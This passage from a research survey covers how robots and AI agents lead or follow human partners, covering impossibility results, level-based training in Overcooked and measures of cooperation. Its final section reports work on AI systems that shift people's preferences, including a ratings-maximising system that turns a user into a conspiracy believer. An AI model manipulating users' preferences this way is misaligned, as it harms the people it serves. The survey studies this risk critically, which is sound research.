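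The last group had a robot that never gave way. Everyone in this group had to change strategy to finish the task, and they rated their robot as less trustworthy than the group with the adaptive robot rated theirs. One participant called it "stubborn". Satisfaction ratings didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

These results support leading when the robot knows which convention is better and people's preferences are weak. The participants had only just formed their preference and acted by clicking buttons, so a worker with years of habit might be harder to lead. People may also dislike following even when they can do it. In *To Lead or to Follow?*, Noormohammadi-Asl, Smith and Dautenhahn (2024) designed a robot task planner that accounts for people's performance and whether they prefer to lead or follow. In other experiments with people, described in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation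 in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) found that teams performed better when both partners adapted than when only the robot did.

### Why no algorithm can succeed with every adaptive partner

The bounded-memory model works because it restricts how people can adapt. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, asked whether a learner could do without such restrictions. Their ego agent, Alice, plays an infinitely repeated game with Bob. She knows the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, but not Bob's strategy. Her adaptive regret is the long-run average payoff she could have earned by always choosing the best single action, minus the average she actually earns. The comparison accounts for how Bob would have responded to that action.

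Some partners are impossible to adapt to for simple reasons. If Bob punishes one wrong opening move forever, Alice can't know in advance which move to avoid. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only "open-ended" partners, who always forgive. If Alice commits to action $e$ from now on, her long-run average payoff will be $\mu_e$, whatever has happened so far.

Their theorem says that even this isn't enough. For any number of actions $N\ge3$, there is a game in which every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner with whom its adaptive regret is at least

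$$\frac12\left(\frac{N-2}{N}-\delta\right)^2,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as one likes. With three actions, the bound is about 0.06, and with ten it is 0.32.

The proof uses a game that pays 1 if Alice and Bob choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Suppose Alice always settles on one action eventually. Bob can choose at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on, he copies her last move if it was the one of the $N$ actions she was least likely to settle on, and otherwise keeps choosing at random. The chance that she has settled on that action is at most $1/N$. If she has settled on any other, she earns an average of $1/N$, although she could have earned 1 by playing that action.

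Now suppose Alice never stops trying different actions. Bob can work out how long she is likely to stay with her current action, choose at random until that time has passed, and only then start to match her. Any action would eventually earn her 1 per round if she stuck to it, but she nearly always leaves too early to find out. Some algorithms settle on an action with some probability and otherwise explore forever. At least one of these two Bobs still does well enough against any such mixture to give the bound.

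To do this, Bob has to know Alice's algorithm and start cooperating just after she gives up. Few human partners would behave like that. For some mixed algorithms, there may be no computer program that can carry out Bob's strategy, and Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

But a partner can be slow to respond without meaning to defeat Alice. If she has kept left 100 times, a partner using fictitious play won't switch until she has kept right more than 100 times. If she tested keeping right for only 50 rounds, she would learn nothing about how well it would eventually work. The longer she has kept left, the longer the test has to be.

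It also isn't enough for Alice to assume that her partners are sensible and get along with each other, as Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*. Members of a group might begin every game with an arbitrary series of moves, like a secret handshake, and refuse to cooperate with anyone who gets it wrong.

Recordings of the group's members playing together can solve this problem, but imitating the members for the whole game would require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the game's length. In Loftin and colleagues' method, the agent follows at first, imitating a member only until the pair reaches a good joint strategy. It then leads by committing to a strategy that gives the partner no reason to move to anything worse.

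### Training in levels

Loftin and Oliehoek also suggest restricting Bob by limiting how deeply he reasons about Alice, a form of the "theory of mind" approach described earlier. In the aisle, a level-0 worker always keeps to one side. A level-1 worker expects the robot to keep to one side, and therefore watches the robot and matches it. A level-2 robot expects the worker to match, so it chooses the better side and stays on it.

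*NestRL* describes these levels with an interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP. A partially observable MDP is an MDP in which the agent can't see the whole state. The interactive version adds the other agent's possible models to the state. For agent $i$ at level $l$, the interactive states are

$$IS_{i,l}=S\times M_{j,l-1},$$

where $S$ contains the states of the environment and $M_{j,l-1}$ the possible models of agent $j$ at the level below. Each model consists of what $j$ believes and the policy $j$ follows as a result. A level-2 robot therefore has to consider what the person believes about the robot.

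Solving an I-POMDP exactly takes far too much computation, so the researchers approximate it by training agents in stages. They start with hand-designed level-0 policies, each committed to one recipe in Overcooked. They then train several level-1 agents, each playing with some of the level-0 policies. Finally, they freeze the level-1 agents and train a level-2 agent to play with them. The level-2 agent uses a recurrent network to summarise its interaction history, and has no explicit nested beliefs.

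Freezing each level should also prevent private signals. Two cooks who learn together might come to start a tomato salad only after one of them has turned round twice, which would confuse anyone else. The researchers call a solution like this a signalling convention, meaning that it relies on an arbitrary protocol and is incompatible with every other solution. They prove that no agent at any level learns one if three conditions hold:

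- The level-0 policies contain no signalling conventions.
- Each later agent earns the highest possible average reward with at least two partners from the level below, and some single policy can play a best response to all of them.
- The partners stay frozen while the agent learns.

The proof goes up one level at a time. Under the second condition, the best agent must play a best response to every partner in its training set. A policy that belongs to a signalling convention works only with a partner who uses the same signals. None of the agent's training partners uses such signals, so the agent can't have learned such a policy.

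Much of the result therefore follows from the definition. The second condition is also demanding, because an agent usually has to spend time finding out who its partner is and so can't always do as well as one that already knows. The theorem doesn't cover partners outside the training set.

### What the levels achieve in Overcooked

In the tests, two cooks had to choose among three recipes without communicating, and each recipe needed an ingredient from each cook's side of the kitchen. The researchers trained six kinds of network in two ways, either with fixed level-0 partners only or in levels, then tested them with unfamiliar level-1 partners who could cook every recipe. LIAM learns to predict its partner's observations and actions, and Generalist has no explicit partner model. The table shows how often the pairs succeeded.

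| Network | Fixed partners only | Trained in levels |
|---|---|---|
| NestRL | 63% | 82% |
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMx | 35% | 92% |
| LILI | 44% | 68% |

Training in levels raised every score, and three of the other networks scored higher than NestRL's own, so the training seems to matter more than the network's design. But the test partners were level-1 agents trained in the same way as the partners in the nested training, which gave an advantage to agents that had practised with similar partners. Each network's partners also shared its design, so comparisons between rows are less exact.

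The agents' behaviour explains much of the improvement. Level-1 agents learned to wait, and committed to a recipe after their level-0 partner in 85.5% of episodes. Two agents that both wait can get stuck. The level-2 agent learned to break the deadlock by committing first in about 80% of episodes, and its partner usually followed. Agents trained only with fixed partners committed first in 23% to 46% of episodes.

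When partners could cook only some of the recipes, the level-2 agent learned to test which ones by picking up one ingredient and holding it. A partner who could cook that recipe fetched the matching ingredient after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for one who could not. If the agent had picked the wrong recipe, it switched in 61% of episodes, but only 21% of the episodes with a switch succeeded.

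The researchers also compared these agents with agents that learned together simultaneously. Those that learned together always succeeded with their training partners but only 18.75% of the time with unfamiliar ones, even though some had learned the same recipe. The success rate of agents trained in levels fell by 4.9 to 27.7 percentage points with unfamiliar partners. This is consistent with the theorem, but it also shows that some of these agents still relied partly on familiar partners.

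In the study with people, 25 participants each played ten episodes with NestRL and ten with PACE. They completed the recipe in 79.6% of episodes with NestRL and 52.0% with PACE. Their success rate rose over the five episodes of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE. They also rated NestRL more adaptive (4.4 versus 2.6). But this PACE agent had trained only with fixed partners. With simulated partners, a PACE network trained in levels did as well as NestRL, so the study doesn't show which agent design is better for people.

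ConventionPlay uses similar levels but trains its level-2 agent with both fixed and adaptive partners. The adaptive partners know only some of the conventions, so the agent has to find out which conventions it can lead them to. Sriraman and colleagues tested it in a 20-round matching game where some options were worth more than others. With a partner committed to the worst option, it tried better options for three to six rounds before giving in, while most other methods gave in after one to three.

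This persistence lowered scores only slightly with fixed partners. On a normalised scale, ConventionPlay scored 36.6 with them, while FCP, which learns only to follow, scored 37.4. With adaptive partners, ConventionPlay scored 52.6 and FCP scored 24.0. A version of CoMeDi came closest to ConventionPlay with adaptive partners, scoring 48.1, but it scored only 29.0 with fixed ones.

### If people don't reason in levels

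Ordering the levels avoids the impossibility theorem by restricting the partner. In the theorem, Bob can defeat Alice because his strategy depends on her algorithm. A level-1 partner learns only from level-0 policies and is then frozen, so its strategy can't depend on the level-2 agent's algorithm. If there are also only a few such partners and each responds within a limited time, a level-2 Alice can try each convention for longer than any of them would take to respond.

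This is not a guarantee for real partners. Loftin and Oliehoek leave algorithms with proven regret bounds under such a hierarchy to future work, and the NestRL theorem is about private signals, not regret. The evidence that the levels help comes from experiments.

The NestRL researchers acknowledge that people may adapt in other ways and are sometimes irrational. How much this matters depends on what people do instead. Someone who copies the robot's last choice is easy to lead, even though they don't reason about the robot, but someone who always cooks the same recipe will block a robot that insists on another. ConventionPlay's training includes such inflexible partners. NestRL's level-2 agent trains only with adaptive ones, so it may be slower to give way.

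If the person also reasons at level 2, both partners will commit first and expect the other to follow, so they will clash if they choose different recipes. The researchers haven't modelled partners at level 3 or above. Their study with people measured success but not how participants reasoned, so the high success rate doesn't show that people reason in levels. A robot could instead estimate how often its partner gives way, as Nikolaidis and colleagues do, and hold out or follow accordingly.

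The next step would be to lead people who are still learning. Li's (2026) thesis, *From Following to Leading*, starts with ChefBench, a harder version of Overcooked in which teams of people still do much better than teams of agents. It then presents TALENTS as a way to adapt to a partner, and examines how an agent that models its teammate's learning could steer the pair towards better conventions. The 119-person study described earlier tested TALENTS, so it supports the part of the thesis about following.

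### When the score hides who is adapting

A high score doesn't necessarily mean the agent is cooperating, since the person may be doing all the adapting. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measure cooperation by counting how often one partner's action enables a later action by the other. For example, one cook puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up. They call this interdependence constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and doesn't just go back and forth between the cooks.

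One study paired 31 people with four existing agents in two Overcooked kitchens. In the kitchen where neither cook could make soup alone, the score and the number of constructive hand-overs were strongly correlated ($r=0.81$). In the kitchen where each cook could work alone, the correlation was weak ($r=0.19$). The strong correlation is partly automatic, because every soup in the first kitchen requires hand-overs.

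The agents failed to act on 70% to 98% of people's attempts to start a hand-over when cooperation was optional, and on 37% to 41% when it was necessary. An agent can therefore get a good score while its partner keeps putting onions on the counter that the agent doesn't pick up.

Ignoring a hand-over isn't always a mistake, since working separately is sometimes just as fast. In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for constructive hand-overs during training. The agents made more of these hand-overs, but their scores stayed about the same. The measure also doesn't count help that involves no object, such as keeping out of a partner's way, so it is most useful alongside the score, as a check on whether an agent ever responds to its partner's lead.

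### Could leading change what people want?

When a robot leads someone to turn a table the other way, it changes what the person does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider AI systems that can also change what people want. They add a variable $\theta$ to the MDP to represent the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change $\theta$, and the reward for an action depends on $\theta$. There may then be no policy that is best under every $\theta$ the person could come to have.

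In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises Bob's ratings over more than two steps, its best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. A system that looks only one step ahead wouldn't do this, but it could still influence users in other harmful ways. Clickbait, for example, raises a user's reward now and lowers their trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

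Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a problem with each:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores what they wanted before |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Can still lead to harmful influence |
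| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on $\theta$ allowed | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, one step ahead | Limits the AI but still allows some influence |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version of the person | Often allows only inaction |

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, requires unambiguous desirability, which means that an AI may influence someone only if every version of that person would like the result at least as much as what would have happened had the AI done nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, it selects a Pareto-optimal one, so any other qualifying policy that is better for one version of the person is worse for another.

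The table-carrying robot could meet this standard. If the person only wants to get the table out safely, they would approve of the better direction both before and after changing their mind. Leading a worker who enjoys planning their own day is harder to justify. After months with a robot that always takes the lead, the worker might come to prefer not deciding. A robot that maximised the worker's satisfaction at each moment could have an incentive to bring about that change, even though the worker would have objected at the start.

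Carroll and colleagues argue that refusing to model influence doesn't prevent it. In their view, most systems that work with people will affect those people's preferences whether or not anyone intends it, and a designer who assumes fixed preferences can't see when this happens. They also point out that companies don't need the Carroll framework to train systems to influence people, because they can already do so by rewarding the desired result.

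Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026) go further in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*. They want agents to model people's trust, expectations and comfort, and to influence these states deliberately. For example, a robot might slow down to win back a user's trust. They acknowledge that any agent that can influence people for good can also manipulate them. But they argue that the model must represent this influence before designers can restrict it, for instance by limiting how fast the agent may change someone's trust.

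Tsoi and colleagues propose rewarding the agent for the person's satisfaction, which the agent can influence. Their proposal therefore has the same weakness as real-time reward unless the safeguards work, and they leave those safeguards to future work. Designers would need to limit the total change as well as its speed, since small steps can add up.

A robot could also explain its reasons to the person. Some participants in the table study guessed at the robot's reasons, one suggesting that "maybe the robot could not move backwards". If the robot had told them that it needed to face the door to see the exit, they could have decided for themselves whether to follow. Explanations are less useful when the robot has learned its policy by trial and error and neither the robot nor its designer can explain why the policy works.
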